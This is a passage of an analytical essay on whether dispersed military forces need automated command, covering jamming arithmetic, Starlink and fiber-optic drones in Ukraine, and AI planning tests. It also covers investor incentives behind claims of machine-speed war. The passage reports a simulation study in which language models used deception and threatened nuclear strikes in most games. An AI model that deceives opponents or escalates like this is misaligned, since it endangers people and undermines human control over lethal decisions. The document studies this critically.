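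### Reports in, orders out, both in time

A central commander, whether a person or a machine, needs reports from the units and has to get orders back to them. By the time a unit receives its order, the information behind that order has an age of

age of information = reporting delay + deciding time + order delay

How much delay is acceptable depends on the task. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a paper for the British research institute RUSI, compares supply robots with FPV (first-person view) drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's camera. A two-second video delay does little harm to a robot moving at 15 kilometers an hour, which covers about eight meters in that time. An FPV pilot with the same delay would probably crash, because a drone flying at 60 kilometers an hour covers 33 meters. An order to move a missile battery overnight could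 arrive half an hour late without much harm. Central command is therefore easier to maintain than remote piloting, and most of the evidence from Ukraine concerns piloting.

An enemy has several ways to interfere.

| Enemy action | Reports to the center | Orders to units | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Noise drowns reports at the headquarters or relay | Noise drowns orders near the front | Senders repeat messages until one gets through |
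| Interception | The enemy learns what the center knows | The enemy learns the plan | Orders lose their surprise |
| Location-finding | Units stay silent to avoid attack | Command posts move or stop sending | Messages wait for a safer moment |
| Damage to a relay or satellite | Every unit behind it disappears at once | Orders to those units stop | Traffic takes a slower route, if there is one |

Early FPV drones sent analog video, which was easy to intercept. A soldier who knew the frequency could tune a portable receiver to it and see which target the drone was approaching. Digital links that hop between frequencies have made this much harder, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study based on 38 interviews.

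Even when a message is encrypted, the enemy can detect the transmission and target the antenna, so drone crews keep their antennas away from both the operator and the commander. Watling found that the equipment of a reconnaissance drone team can weigh 1.5 tonnes, so the team cannot move quickly after the enemy locates it. According to CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, Russia regards drone control centers as the Ukrainian tactical center of gravity and concentrates on attacking them. A central computer could be in a bunker hundreds of kilometers away, but units would still have to transmit their reports from the front. A unit is safer if it stops transmitting, but the center then knows less about it.

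### The arithmetic of jamming

A jammer has to drown the message at the receiver, so its distance from the receiver matters most. In open space, with equal antennas,

jamming-to-signal ratio = (jammer power / transmitter power) × (link distance / jammer distance)²

Suppose a headquarters sends an order with one watt to a unit 10 kilometers away, while a 10-watt jammer operates five kilometers from the unit. At the unit, the jamming is 10 × 2² = 40 times as strong as the order. A radio with 20 decibels of jamming resistance can read a signal through noise 100 times as strong, so the order gets through. If the jammer moves to two kilometers from the unit, the ratio rises to 10 × 5² = 250, and the link fails. The jammer must be within about 3.2 kilometers of the unit to break the link.

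The unit's reports might still reach headquarters even if the unit could not receive messages back. If the jammer is two kilometers beyond the unit, it is 12 kilometers from headquarters, and the ratio there is only about 7 to 1, or 8 decibels.

Radios get much of their resistance by spreading a message over a wider band of frequencies than it needs. Ignoring losses,

gain from spreading = bandwidth / data rate

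A link that sends 100,000 bits a second over 10 megahertz has a gain of 100, the 20 decibels in the example. At 10,000 bits a second the gain is 1,000, or 30 decibels, and the order would get through even with the jammer two kilometers away. But video at two million bits a second has a gain of only five, or 7 decibels, and would fail with the jammer five kilometers away. Similarly, GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* finds that jamming control links has not broken Ukraine's small-drone force, but that video remains an acute weakness for both sides.

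Short coded messages help the case for central command, because a system that exchanges them with its units is much harder to cut off than one that needs video from every unit. But the drones then have to interpret their own video and send only the result, so even a central system needs capable software on its drones to resist jamming.

The formula also leaves out hills, better antennas and the number of frequencies the jammer has to cover. In 2023, FPV drones mostly used two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. Molloy reports that their frequencies later ranged from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and that neither side's jammers could cover all of them along the whole front. A 10-watt jammer that spread its power evenly over that range would put about 0.11 watts into any 10-megahertz channel. Even at two kilometers, the ratio would be less than 3.

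### When the network splits

Suppose a central system directs 40 drones, and jamming cuts off 15 of them for 20 minutes. Just before losing contact, one of the 15 reported an enemy rocket launcher driving out of a barn.

The center can wait for the link to return. If the 15 drones have 30 minutes of battery left, waiting will use 20 of those minutes, and the launcher may escape.

The center can also act on the last report and send some of the other 25 drones. But a launcher that drives at 30 kilometers an hour could be up to 10 kilometers away after 20 minutes, so in open country it could be anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometers. After five minutes, the area would have been only about 20 square kilometers. The center also doesn't know whether the missing drones have already destroyed the launcher.

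Or it can let the 15 drones act alone, under rules it gave them earlier. They can detect the launcher, but no one can tell them that a friendly patrol has just reached the same road. Both groups may attack the same target, or each may leave it to the other.

Database designers face a similar limit, known as the CAP theorem. When a network splits, a system cannot guarantee both that every part keeps answering requests and that all the answers agree. A bank can refuse withdrawals until its computers reconnect, or allow them and risk paying out the same money twice.

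Faster computing does not remove this choice. If the center needs one minute to decide and the link is down for 20 minutes, the unit acts on information at least 21 minutes old. A computer that decides in a millisecond would reduce that minimum to about 20 minutes.

Better software could still help. It might predict which road the launcher will take, which improves the second option as long as the enemy does nothing unusual. It could also prepare instructions for the third option. Ten yes-or-no events can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, far more than a human staff could plan for, but a program could write an instruction for each. The drones would then have to work out for themselves which of the 1,024 cases applied. Giving every drone a copy of the central program has the same difficulty, because identical programs reach the same decision only if they have the same information, which the split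 prevents.

A human headquarters has to make this choice too. Broken links are therefore an argument against having any center decide everything, but they aren't evidence that a general would run the center better than a machine.

### Jamming and fiber-optic drones in Ukraine

Small explosive drones cause about 80 percent of battlefield casualties in Ukraine, according to The Kyiv Independent, so both armies try hard to break the links that guide them. Watling reports that electronic warfare, which includes jamming, can effectively close part of the battlefield to radio-controlled FPV drones. It also disrupts the links of the side that uses it. Ukrainian assault units jam heavily while their infantry attacks, even though they know this makes many of their own drones inefficient, so they depend more on unguided artillery during the attack. Even a platoon has to coordinate its vehicles' jammers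 with its own radios. Units that fail to do this harm their own side, which can cause whole operations to fail.

Jamming adds to the coordination load, which supporters of automation can cite in their favor. Software could plan who may jam which frequency and when, and that would be automated control. A headquarters could send out the schedule before the attack, while the links still worked.

It is hard to tell how many drones jamming brings down. Army Technology cites reports that fiber-optic drones, which are immune to jamming, fail to hit their targets up to 80 percent of the time. If that is roughly right, a high failure rate among radio-controlled drones doesn't show that jamming is the cause, because bad weather and gunfire stop both kinds.

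A fiber-optic drone sends video and receives the pilot's commands through a thin glass cable that it unrolls behind it. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert on electronic warfare, first documented Russian models in March 2024. Molloy puts their typical range in January 2026 at 15 to 25 kilometers, with later reports of 40 to 50. The Atlantic Council, a US research institute, argues that these drones helped make Ukraine's position in the Russian region of Kursk unsustainable before it withdrew in March 2025. They contributed to Ukraine losing 25 percent more vehicles there than Russia did, though that figure includes losses from all causes.

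The cable has its own drawbacks. The spool is heavy, and in woods the drone has to fly slowly to avoid snagging the cable, which makes it easier for soldiers to hit with shotguns. In January 2026 Ukraine was still struggling to make enough of these drones to a consistent standard, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). Watling adds that the enemy can still find and attack the pilots.

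The more important limit for central command is that the cable connects only one pilot with one drone. Fiber protects the pilot's control of the drone, but not the separate link the pilot still needs to headquarters.

### The Starlink cut-off of February 2026

The Russian and Ukrainian armies have both relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the US company SpaceX. From late 2025, Russian units mounted its terminals on drones, including the Molniya, a cheap drone of plywood and foam with an average range of 30 kilometers. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) reports that with Starlink, pilots could steer the Molniya against trucks on a highway up to 100 kilometers behind the front, and that Ukrainian jamming had little effect on the link. This is good evidence that a force can keep a long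 link working under electronic attack.

The link then failed because SpaceX, at Ukraine's request, restricted Starlink on February 1, 2026. Within days, only terminals registered with the Ukrainian government worked in Ukraine. Russian pilots had to pass on information by radio, which a Ukrainian officer said he could intercept (Post, 2026, *‘Don’t believe in fairy tales’*). The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* reported that Russian troops were publicly asking for equipment to fill the gaps.

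Accounts of the damage differ. A Ukrainian drone operator estimated in The Star's *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) that the Russians had lost half of their offensive capacity, but this was one soldier's guess about his enemy, less than three weeks after the cutoff. Russia's Defense Ministry claimed that the loss had not affected its drone units at all, which angered pro-war Russian bloggers, according to blue News. The Russian propagandist Alexander Sladkov, quoted in The Insider, wrote that control over parts of the front had fallen back to the level of 2022. His remark carries some weight because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate Russian difficulties.

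Still, the Russian army kept fighting. In the same update, OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, reported both worse Russian communications and further Russian gains around Kostiantynivka and Kupiansk. *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline* reports that Russian shelling had increased again by mid-February, though largely against positions that the Russians had mapped long before. That resembles the second option in a split network, because old information is still good enough for a target that doesn't move. The article also quotes Colonel Markus Reisner of the Austrian army, who thought the effect might be limited so far.

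Ukraine depends on Starlink even more. The Insider calls it the main tool for communications and combat command across Ukraine's armed forces, and says only a few thousand of their terminals use Starshield, the better-protected military version. If a central machine commander relied on such a network, one company's decision could cut it off from most of its units. A state with its own satellites would avoid that risk but would have to protect them.

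Good links make remote control possible over great distances. In March 2026 Ukrainian operators shot down Russian Shahed attack drones with interceptors they flew remotely, and Ukraine's defense minister said in April that such operators could work from hundreds or even thousands of kilometers away. Molloy describes crews controlling interceptors from Kyiv, Lviv or abroad. A force may therefore be able to direct its air defense centrally from the rear, while its units at the front, near the jammers, often have to act without central direction.

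### What happens after a drone loses its pilot

In another case, the 10-watt jammer is on the vehicle that an FPV drone is attacking, and the pilot is 10 kilometers from the vehicle with the one-watt transmitter. The pilot loses control when the drone is about 2.4 kilometers from the vehicle and 7.6 from the pilot. At 60 kilometers an hour, the drone must then fly without control for almost two and a half minutes to reach the vehicle. If a second drone relays the signal from two kilometers behind the first, the pilot keeps control until the first drone is about 630 meters from the vehicle, which reduces the time without control to 38 seconds.

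Computer vision can cover a gap like that by steering toward an object the pilot has already marked. According to MeriTalk's account of General Caine's speech, some drones can also do this without GPS. A gap of more than two minutes is much harder to cover because the target may not be visible when the link fails, so the software would have to find it first.

The Ukrainian operators Watling interviewed in August 2025 thought little of this guidance, which they call "pixel lock." One commander said it caused "a massive reduction in effectiveness" against most targets, and that his pilots would never use it while they still had video. It worked better against air-defense systems, other drones and jammer antennas, which have regular outlines. Software has probably improved since then, but one of Molloy's interviewees said that makers of fully autonomous interceptors "are not there yet." The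 commander was also comparing the software with a pilot who can see. Once the video is lost, even mediocre guidance is useful if it works better than no guidance.

Jamming makes central command less reliable and weapon autonomy more valuable. A drone that loses its link and finishes attacking the tank its pilot selected is still carrying out the pilot's decision. If it looks for a different target instead, it is assigning its own task, which is automated command at a low level, even though no central machine is involved.

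Commanders can set a rule in advance for a drone that loses its link. It could finish its assigned attack, fly home, or land and wait. Strict rules waste drones and let targets escape, and heavier jamming wastes more drones. In a crewed force, a captain on the spot can make the decision, but a group of drones has nobody on board. Skeptics who cite jamming as an argument against central machine command should accept that it also creates pressure to give the drones more authority.

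### Mesh networks, laser links and local coordination

Supporters of automated command can reply that it doesn't have to be central. The drones could share information and divide the work among themselves, so destroying a headquarters or jamming its link would not stop them.

The jamming formula supports this idea. If two drones 200 meters apart each transmit with one watt, and the 10-watt jammer is two kilometers from the receiving drone, the ratio is 10 × (0.2 / 2)² = 0.1, so the neighbor's signal is ten times stronger than the jamming. The same conditions cut the link to a headquarters 10 kilometers away. Drones that fly close together can also transmit with less power, which makes them harder to locate.

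In a mesh network, each drone passes messages to the next, so such short links can carry them farther. Russia has fitted mesh modems to some of its Shaheds. According to Beskrestnov, it used a group of them on February 1, 2026, to hit a bus carrying miners near Ternivka, killing at least 12 people. A Ukrainian expert cited by the Institute for the Study of War says an operator can still steer a Shahed that has lost its own connection if others in the group can pass on the signal. Operators combine manual control with algorithms and some AI. So far the mesh mainly gives human operators a better link to their drones, and it doesn't show that drones can command themselves.

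A mesh also needs enough drones in the right places. If a message has to cross five links, and each works 90 percent of the time, it gets through 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of the time. With three separate routes of five links, the chance that at least one works is 93 percent. That assumes the routes fail independently, but one strong jammer or a few interceptors could break several at once. The Institute for the Study of War doubts that a mesh can give Russia the precision it had with Starlink, because Russia would have to fly many modem-equipped Shaheds at the same time.

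Laser links are much harder to jam or intercept, since the beam is narrow and an enemy generally has to get into its path. A narrow beam is also hard to keep pointed. One that spreads by one milliradian is only 10 meters wide after 10 kilometers, and two moving drones would have to keep each other inside it. Fog or thick smoke can block the beam. In November 2025, several days of dense fog hid a Russian column near Pokrovsk from Ukrainian drones, and similar weather could also have cut any laser links they used. Lasers seem better suited to satellites and high-flying relays than to drones flying among trees.

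Whether local coordination amounts to automated command depends on what the drones decide among themselves. If a person has chosen ten targets and the drones decide which drone attacks each one, part of control is automated. If the drones can also add targets or drop one task for another, some command is automated too, and jamming may prevent anyone from stopping them.

Spreading command doesn't prevent the network from splitting either, but it makes each connected group better able to act alone. That suits decisions that depend on what the group can see. A decision such as who gets the last long-range missiles still needs reports from every group, whether a person or a machine makes it.

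## Data, judgment and the human work behind automated systems

A commander who received every report on time would still have to judge how much each possible result matters. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that advances in AI make this judgment more valuable. If they are right, a force that automates more will depend more on people, which counts against step 6 of the forcing argument.

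### Cheap prediction and three military tasks

Georgia Tech's account of the argument divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means using known information to fill in what is missing, such as tomorrow's weather or the identity of an object in a photograph. Judgment means deciding which outcomes matter and how much. When a good gets cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, gives the example of cheap bread, which increases the market for butter and jam. Machine learning has made prediction easier, which likewise raises the value of good data and clear judgment, either of which an army may lack in war.

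Routing supplies meets both conditions fairly well. An army knows where its depots are and how much each truck carries, and once a commander has ranked the units, everyone can agree that a faster delivery is better. A program that finds a four-hour route where the staff found a six-hour one has made a clear improvement. But if the enemy is shelling the faster route, somebody has to decide how much danger to the drivers is acceptable to save two hours.

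Recognizing a vehicle is mostly prediction, and software can do it well if it has learned from enough good pictures. Deciding whether to fire also takes judgment. Let p be the probability that the vehicle is a missile launcher, B the benefit of destroying a launcher and C the harm of hitting something else by mistake. Firing is worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (B + C)

If a commander thinks a mistake is as bad as a hit is good, she should fire when the probability that the target is correctly identified is above 50 percent. If she thinks a mistake is nine times as bad, perhaps because ambulances use the same road, she should fire only above 90 percent. At 80 percent, she should fire in the first case but not in the second. She cannot determine how much weight to give a mistake by improving the camera.

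Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is weaker for a single vehicle that software can identify reliably. If the software is 99 percent confident, and that confidence is justified, both thresholds give the same answer, so the commander's judgment matters less. Judgment becomes more important mainly because easier prediction produces many more such choices. Setting C too low does far more harm with a thousand doubtful vehicles a day than with one.

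Choosing a campaign's main effort, the part of the operation that gets priority, lacks both the comparable cases needed for prediction and an agreed goal. In 1941 the German leadership had to choose between Kiev and Moscow. Good software might usefully have forecast the truck and train shortages each choice would cause. But it would have had few comparable campaigns to help predict whether losing either city would break the Soviet Union, and the Germans disagreed about what they were trying to achieve.

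### Why commercial success may not carry over to war

Lindsay's 2023 article explains why data and judgment are easier to find in business than in war. Companies operate under laws, shared technical standards and stable expectations, and they repeat the same transactions millions of times. In war, each side lies to the other and tries to spoil its information, and people on the same side often disagree about their aims. Lindsay tests war against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell consider favorable to machine learning.

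| Favorable condition | Lindsay's view of war |
|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs and outputs | Hundreds of factors interact |
| Many past examples | Each war has unique episodes |
| Clear goals and feedback | Goals are disputed and change |
| No long reasoning from background knowledge | Most command decisions need it |
| No need for a detailed explanation | Commanders have to justify their decisions |
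| Tolerance for error | Often present, but not in a nuclear operation or hostage rescue |
| A pattern that changes slowly | Both sides keep innovating |
| No physical skill or mobility | War is physically demanding, even for staff officers |

The slow-change condition is a problem for the forcing argument, because if AI speeds up war as its supporters predict, whatever a system has learned will go out of date sooner.

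Lindsay concludes that standardized tasks in areas such as logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis are the best candidates for automation. This is a problem for skeptics whose case relies on hierarchy and doctrine. Procedures reduce the coordination load, but they also standardize the remaining work so that software can do it. A kill box with fixed altitude limits is much easier to program than an arrangement two officers improvise over the radio. Skeptics should therefore expect machines to take over a good deal of control.

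He also expects automation to create more human work. People have to obtain the data, repair the software, adapt it when the enemy does something new, and settle disputes between agencies and allies about who may see what. Secrecy makes all of this harder. The enemy will try to corrupt the data, or move the fighting to places and targets the system wasn't trained for. Igloo White followed this pattern, because its computers depended on crews who kept planting new sensors.

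This is a forecast drawn from economics and history, and Lindsay does not measure how many people a given system needs. AI has since taken over some of the programming, so the number might fall. More importantly, people can support a system without being in command. An air force could employ thousands of engineers to maintain a program that assigns every aircraft without human approval. Lindsay shows that such a force would still depend on people, but not that any of them would make the decisions during a battle.

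### Parnas and software that has to work the first time

Lindsay takes his best historical example from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's research program for an automated defense against ballistic missiles. David Parnas resigned from its panel on battle-management computing and published his reasons. He argued that software that directs weapons has to include assumptions about what enemy missiles and decoys look like. The enemy can change their appearance on the day of the attack, and nobody can test the system under realistic conditions beforehand.

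Parnas knew that military software often starts out unreliable and improves through repairs in the field. Programmers flew by helicopter to Navy ships, and the trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A nuclear missile attack would last 30 to 90 minutes, leaving no time for such repairs.

He was writing about programs made of explicit rules. Current AI models learn from examples, but they are also hard to test. Suppose a modern system fights 1,000 independent simulated battles without a serious failure. If its failure rate were 0.3 percent, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of doing this (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably lower. But that holds only for battles like those in the simulator. The 1,000 successes don't show how often the system would fail if the enemy used a decoy that the designers never imagined.

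Working missile defenses such as Iron Dome do not refute Parnas, because they have faced repeated attacks and their engineers could correct mistakes between attacks. A program that had to command thousands of dispersed units on the first day of a war with a major power would be much closer to the case he described. Supporters of automation can reply that generals also enter their first war untested. That is fair, so a useful test would compare the machine's failures with a general's instead of demanding proof that the machine is correct.

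### What insiders told King

King's *AI, Automation, and War* (2025) offers evidence from inside the organizations that use AI. King, a sociologist who had earlier studied divisional headquarters, interviewed people in armed forces, government, think tanks and technology companies in the United States, Britain and Israel. Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026) puts the number of interviewees at 123, while the reviewer Alnajar, an India's World review with the same title as the book, and an endorsement on the publisher's page all give 126. The higher figure is probably right, and the difference is too small to affect the findings.

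King finds that AI helps headquarters plan, find targets and conduct cyber operations, but does not replace their commanders. He compares planning software to a digital map, which helps a commander but does not make the decision, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*. Language models could suggest hypotheses and combine intelligence reports, but people still had to interpret the results. Civilian technicians also had to work inside headquarters to keep the systems useful, as one would expect from Lindsay's argument.

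King's evidence from Israel is harder to fit to his conclusion. According to Alnajar, the Gospel system raised the number of targets from between 50 and 100 a year to 100 a day, and Lavender produced 428 a day. Each Lavender target got a 20-second check, so one officer could check all 428 in less than two and a half hours. The check was meant to confirm that the person was male, and an officer who checks only that leaves nearly all of the targeting decision to the machine. King answers that deferring to AI is still a collective human choice, but Alnajar objects that choosing to defer is different from exercising meaningful oversight.

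Simona Soare raised a related objection at the book's launch. According to the University of Exeter's account, she suggested that AI might soon filter information in a way that framed or even determined what a commander thought. This resembles the triage trap described earlier. Interviews are a poor way to detect it because commanders cannot report options they never saw, and officers have some reason to say they are in charge. King's study is good evidence of how three allied militaries had organized their use of AI by about 2025, but it was not designed to show how well later systems could command.

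### Tests of AI planning in 2025 and 2026

An Air Force experiment called DASH-3 poses a harder problem for skeptics. AI systems produced courses of action in under a minute, accounting for risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces, while people took about 19 minutes. The U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made. Breaking Defense (2026) adds that the team saw no hallucinations (false information that a model makes up), whereas planning algorithms made subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests.

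The comparison is between the best machine and typical human performance, and the Air Force was reporting on its own project. A plan can also be viable without serving the right aim. Still, a gap of 49 percentage points is hard to dismiss, and it suggests that human planners under time pressure perform worse than skeptics tend to assume.

The previous experiment, DASH-2, shows why better planning software may increase the need for judgment. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. According to the U.S. Air Force, two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy on par with people's. An officer would need 100 hours to read 6,000 solutions at one minute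 each. The software therefore has to rank them, and someone has to define what makes one solution better than another.

Planning also includes working out what the problem is. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis, in which a staff reads all the available material and states the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve incomplete and partly contradictory documents. They also wrote 1,257 requirements for a good analysis. A separate AI model graded the results.

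The best model got 62 percent of the items right. Together, the 16 models in the main comparison met 58 percent of the requirements answerable from one document, 49 percent of those that involved combining several facts, and 33 percent of those that needed an inference. They were good at listing the limits on an operation, but poor at identifying what the commander still needed to know and which decisions lay ahead. About 60 percent of the failures were omissions. In a crisis set in Cuba, for example, one model listed the regime's weaknesses and called for releasing evidence of killings, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime.

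These are weaknesses in judgment, and an officer could easily miss them because nothing in the text looks wrong. But Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written plans for comparison, so it is unknown how a human staff would have scored. The models also had to keep to 3,000 words, and they scored higher without that limit. The four military planners who checked part of the grading disagreed about what some of the analyses had achieved, splitting evenly on 26 of 190 items. In three of four model families, the stronger model clearly beat the weaker one, so these weaknesses may well shrink as models improve.

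Mission analysis involves no live enemy. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) added an opponent by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play simulated nuclear crises against each other. The models used deception and reasoned about what their adversary would do, which is more than Lindsay's description of AI as prediction would suggest. They also threatened nuclear strikes in 95 percent of the games, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). That figure counts threats, not launches, and Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that the study had not been peer reviewed. The result may reflect the game as much as the models, but it suggests that skill at outthinking an opponent and good judgment about risk need not improve together.

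*Age of LLM* (2026) describes a game in which 15 models fought one another under fog of war, so each had to reason about an opponent it could not fully see. But the 54 matches were too few for each of the 105 possible pairs to meet even once, and games between models do not show how the models would do against experienced officers.

### What longer software tasks show

AI agents, programs that carry out many steps without a person directing each one, can now finish far longer software tasks than they could when Lindsay wrote, and large numbers of them can coordinate with one another. This progress has made part of his case out of date, especially the condition about long chains of reasoning. It also makes machine control of a dispersed force more plausible, because in both settings it is useful to be able to divide up work, track who is waiting for whom and reassign a task after a failure.

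The success of programming agents shows much less about command against an enemy who adapts. A programming agent can usually run a test within minutes, undo a mistake and try again. Its messages to other agents normally arrive, and the code does not change itself to defeat the programmer. A commander may wait days to learn whether an attack worked and cannot bring back a lost battalion. Cyber operations are a partial exception. Success there would be better evidence because a defender can respond while the agent is working.

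Supporters could answer that agents can practice against adaptive opponents in simulations, far more often than any general can fight. This would probably make the agents better at many tactical problems. But a simulated enemy has only the weapons and options that the simulator allows, so Parnas's objection still applies. Somebody also has to decide how many losses a hill or a city is worth when designing the simulator's scoring.

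### Two conclusions that skeptics should keep apart

The evidence in this section mostly concerns whether machines can command well, not whether coordinating a dispersed force requires them to. Skeptics weaken their case when they conflate the two questions, because the next model may disprove any claim about what machines cannot do. DASH-3 has already made it risky to say that software cannot write a workable plan.

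The claim that dispersed forces can be coordinated without automated command rests on procedures that remove the need for decisions, subordinates who make their own decisions, and software that assigns units according to a commander's priorities. None of these depends on machines being bad at command. Better AI could even strengthen the claim, because a commander with a more capable control system can manage more units. As Lacey argues, armed forces will have a reason to use machines as commanders if machines become better at command than people, but that reason doesn't depend on forces being dispersed.

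A wargame could separate the two claims. A machine alone and a human commander with good planning software would each fight a live human enemy, who could study their methods between games. Each would command 20 units and then 2,000. If the machine won 60 percent of its games and the human commander 50 percent with both forces, the machine would be the better commander, but not because it was better at coordinating dispersed units. If the human commander won only 20 percent with 2,000 units while the machine still won 60, the larger force would probably be too large for a person to coordinate, even with software, and the skeptics would be wrong about coordination too.

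## Who gains from claims of machine-speed war

Much of the public case that war will soon move too fast for human decisions rests on testimony, and many of the witnesses sell the software, own shares in companies that do, or compete for the budgets. These interests are a reason to give their testimony less weight on steps 4 and 5 of the forcing argument, which concern the overload of human staffs and the value of speed. How much less depends on what each witness gains and whether anyone has checked the claim.

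### Why investors need the Pentagon to hurry

Schwarz (2025), in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*, explains how venture capital depends on speed. A venture fund buys stakes in young companies and has about ten years to sell them at a profit. Most companies disappoint. By a common rule of thumb, 6 percent of deals produce 60 percent of returns, and most funds aim to get back three to five times what they invest.

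Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 companies, wants $300 million back, and needs six of them to supply 60 percent of it. Each of the six then has to return $30 million, or 30 times the original stake. If the fund wants $500 million, each has to return 50 times its stake. Defense companies rarely grow this much, and the Pentagon's slow purchasing makes it harder. By Schwarz's account, a startup has to show progress for a new round of funding every 12 to 18 months, while most Pentagon contracts took 18 to 24 months to finalize.

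Investors in defense startups have tried to change how the Pentagon buys weapons. They and their companies tell officials that it buys too slowly, that established contractors make the wrong weapons, and that a war with China may be close. Officials who believe this buy sooner. The startup's sales rise, other investors value it more highly, and early investors can sell their shares. They profit even if the war never comes, as long as it seems plausible until they sell.

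Schwarz, a political theorist, has good evidence that investors want faster purchasing. Thirteen firms asked for reforms in an open letter to the defense secretary in 2023. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spent $1 million on lobbying that year, and venture firms employ more than 50 former Pentagon officials. She has less evidence that investors changed what officers believe about battle. She cites the Army's "10X Platoon", an experiment meant to help soldiers make better decisions ten times faster, but a platoon leader could want that without investors' influence. The argument also involves two kinds of speed, in purchasing and in command. A Pentagon that bought drones in six months instead of six years could still leave every command decision to a general.

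Schwarz (2026) goes further in *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War*, writing that funding timelines leave startups "compelled to overpromise". She traces military talk of "10x" improvement to investment circles, where a book co-written by Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel popularized it. Britain now wants an army "10x more lethal", a goal she calls meaningless. She also suggests that venture capital may make war more likely, but her evidence is mostly what investors say rather than any conflict they helped cause. In her 2025 article, she concedes that some of the industry's claims may prove true and that greater autonomy might bring an advantage in combat.

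Stoniš (2025), an investor, replies to her earlier argument in *Europe's Defense Tech Debate Needs Context, Not Moral Panic*, saying that speed is not recklessness and that serious investors obey export controls and sanctions. His strongest point is that EU members would have spent about €1.1 trillion more on defense if they had spent 2 percent of GDP on it every year since 2006, and he doubts that public money alone can now close the gap. Stoniš has a stake of his own, as a board member of a fund that the arms manufacturer Czechoslovak Group helps to manage, but his argument holds up reasonably well as a case for buying and building faster. It doesn't address how quickly anyone has to make decisions in battle.

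### How much money is involved

Estimates of defense-technology investment differ so much that a writer can support almost any story by choosing among them.

| Period | PitchBook's count | Other counts |
|---|---:|---|
| 2022 | $35.8 billion | |
| 2023 | $34.9 billion | |
| 2024 | $27.2 billion | $7.3 billion (CB Insights) |
| 2025 | $49.1 billion | $17.9 billion (CB Insights), $29 billion (S&P Global) |
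| January to September 2026 | about $75 billion | $27.1 billion (Dealroom and Resilience Media) |

PitchBook, which sells data on private investment, counts companies that mainly serve civilians if their products also have military uses. Fast Company's *Pitchbook says defense tech is a stalwart* (2024) gives its first two totals, and Defense News' *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (2026) gives the next two and the CB Insights figures. The S&P Global figure is from Struta (2026). The 2026 total combines $19.8 billion in the first quarter, from Garfinkle's *The defense tech boom has become a bubble—or it will be soon* (2026), with $37.9 billion in the third, from UA.News' *Venture investment in defense technology reached $37.9 billion*. The third quarter was 117.5 percent above the second, so the second came to about $17.4 billion. The lower count for 2026, from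 UA.News' *Private equity investment in defense technology reaches $4 billion*, covers only startups in NATO and allied countries.

If PitchBook counted the same way throughout, investment fell by about a quarter between 2022 and 2024, so it has not grown as steadily as claims of machine-speed war. The record third quarter also did not involve many more companies than the first. The number of deals rose from 262 to 269, while the average deal grew from about $76 million to $141 million.

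The prices depend on expectations. Garfinkle reports that early-stage defense startups are raising money at 17 to 50 times their revenue. Brian Schimpf, the chief executive of the drone and software maker Anduril, told her conference that he sees "a bit of a bubble". His co-founder Trae Stephens, also a venture investor, said there was so much hype that investors hardly care whether a company has production contracts. Their comments look more credible because they go against the speakers' interest, though Anduril would benefit if its smaller rivals found it harder to raise money.

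### What each party says and what it gains

Among software vendors, Palantir has the best-documented interest. In 2024 its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told a House committee that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users and urged Congress to provide more money, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). The ceiling on the Maven contract rose from $480 million in 2024 to $1.3 billion in May 2025. In March 2026 the Pentagon's deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a stable place in the budget. In August the Pentagon added up to $244 million of work without competitive bids. *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that agencies were instructed by memo to find uses for the company's software.

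Yet Palantir says that people select and approve the targets, and it does not claim to sell automated command. It has an obvious interest in attributing these decisions to people, since whoever makes them may also have to answer for them.

Schwarz quotes Anduril's co-founder Palmer Luckey as saying that AI-powered weapons will give "the ability to swiftly win any war we are forced to enter". In October, Anduril let employees sell shares at a price that valued the company at $90 billion, up from $61 billion in May (Dina, 2026, *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*). The same month, the Army awarded it a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to expand the data layer of a new command-and-control system, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anduril tender offer would value it near $90 billion*. Luckey had just become co-director of Project Meridian, a government effort to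 develop military capabilities, while his company competed for Pentagon contracts.

Investors are sometimes open about their interest in war itself. PitchBook's *Defense Tech* page lists a research note from May 2026 called "Operation Epic Fury Changed Everything: Here's Who Wins", in which the winners are companies and investors.

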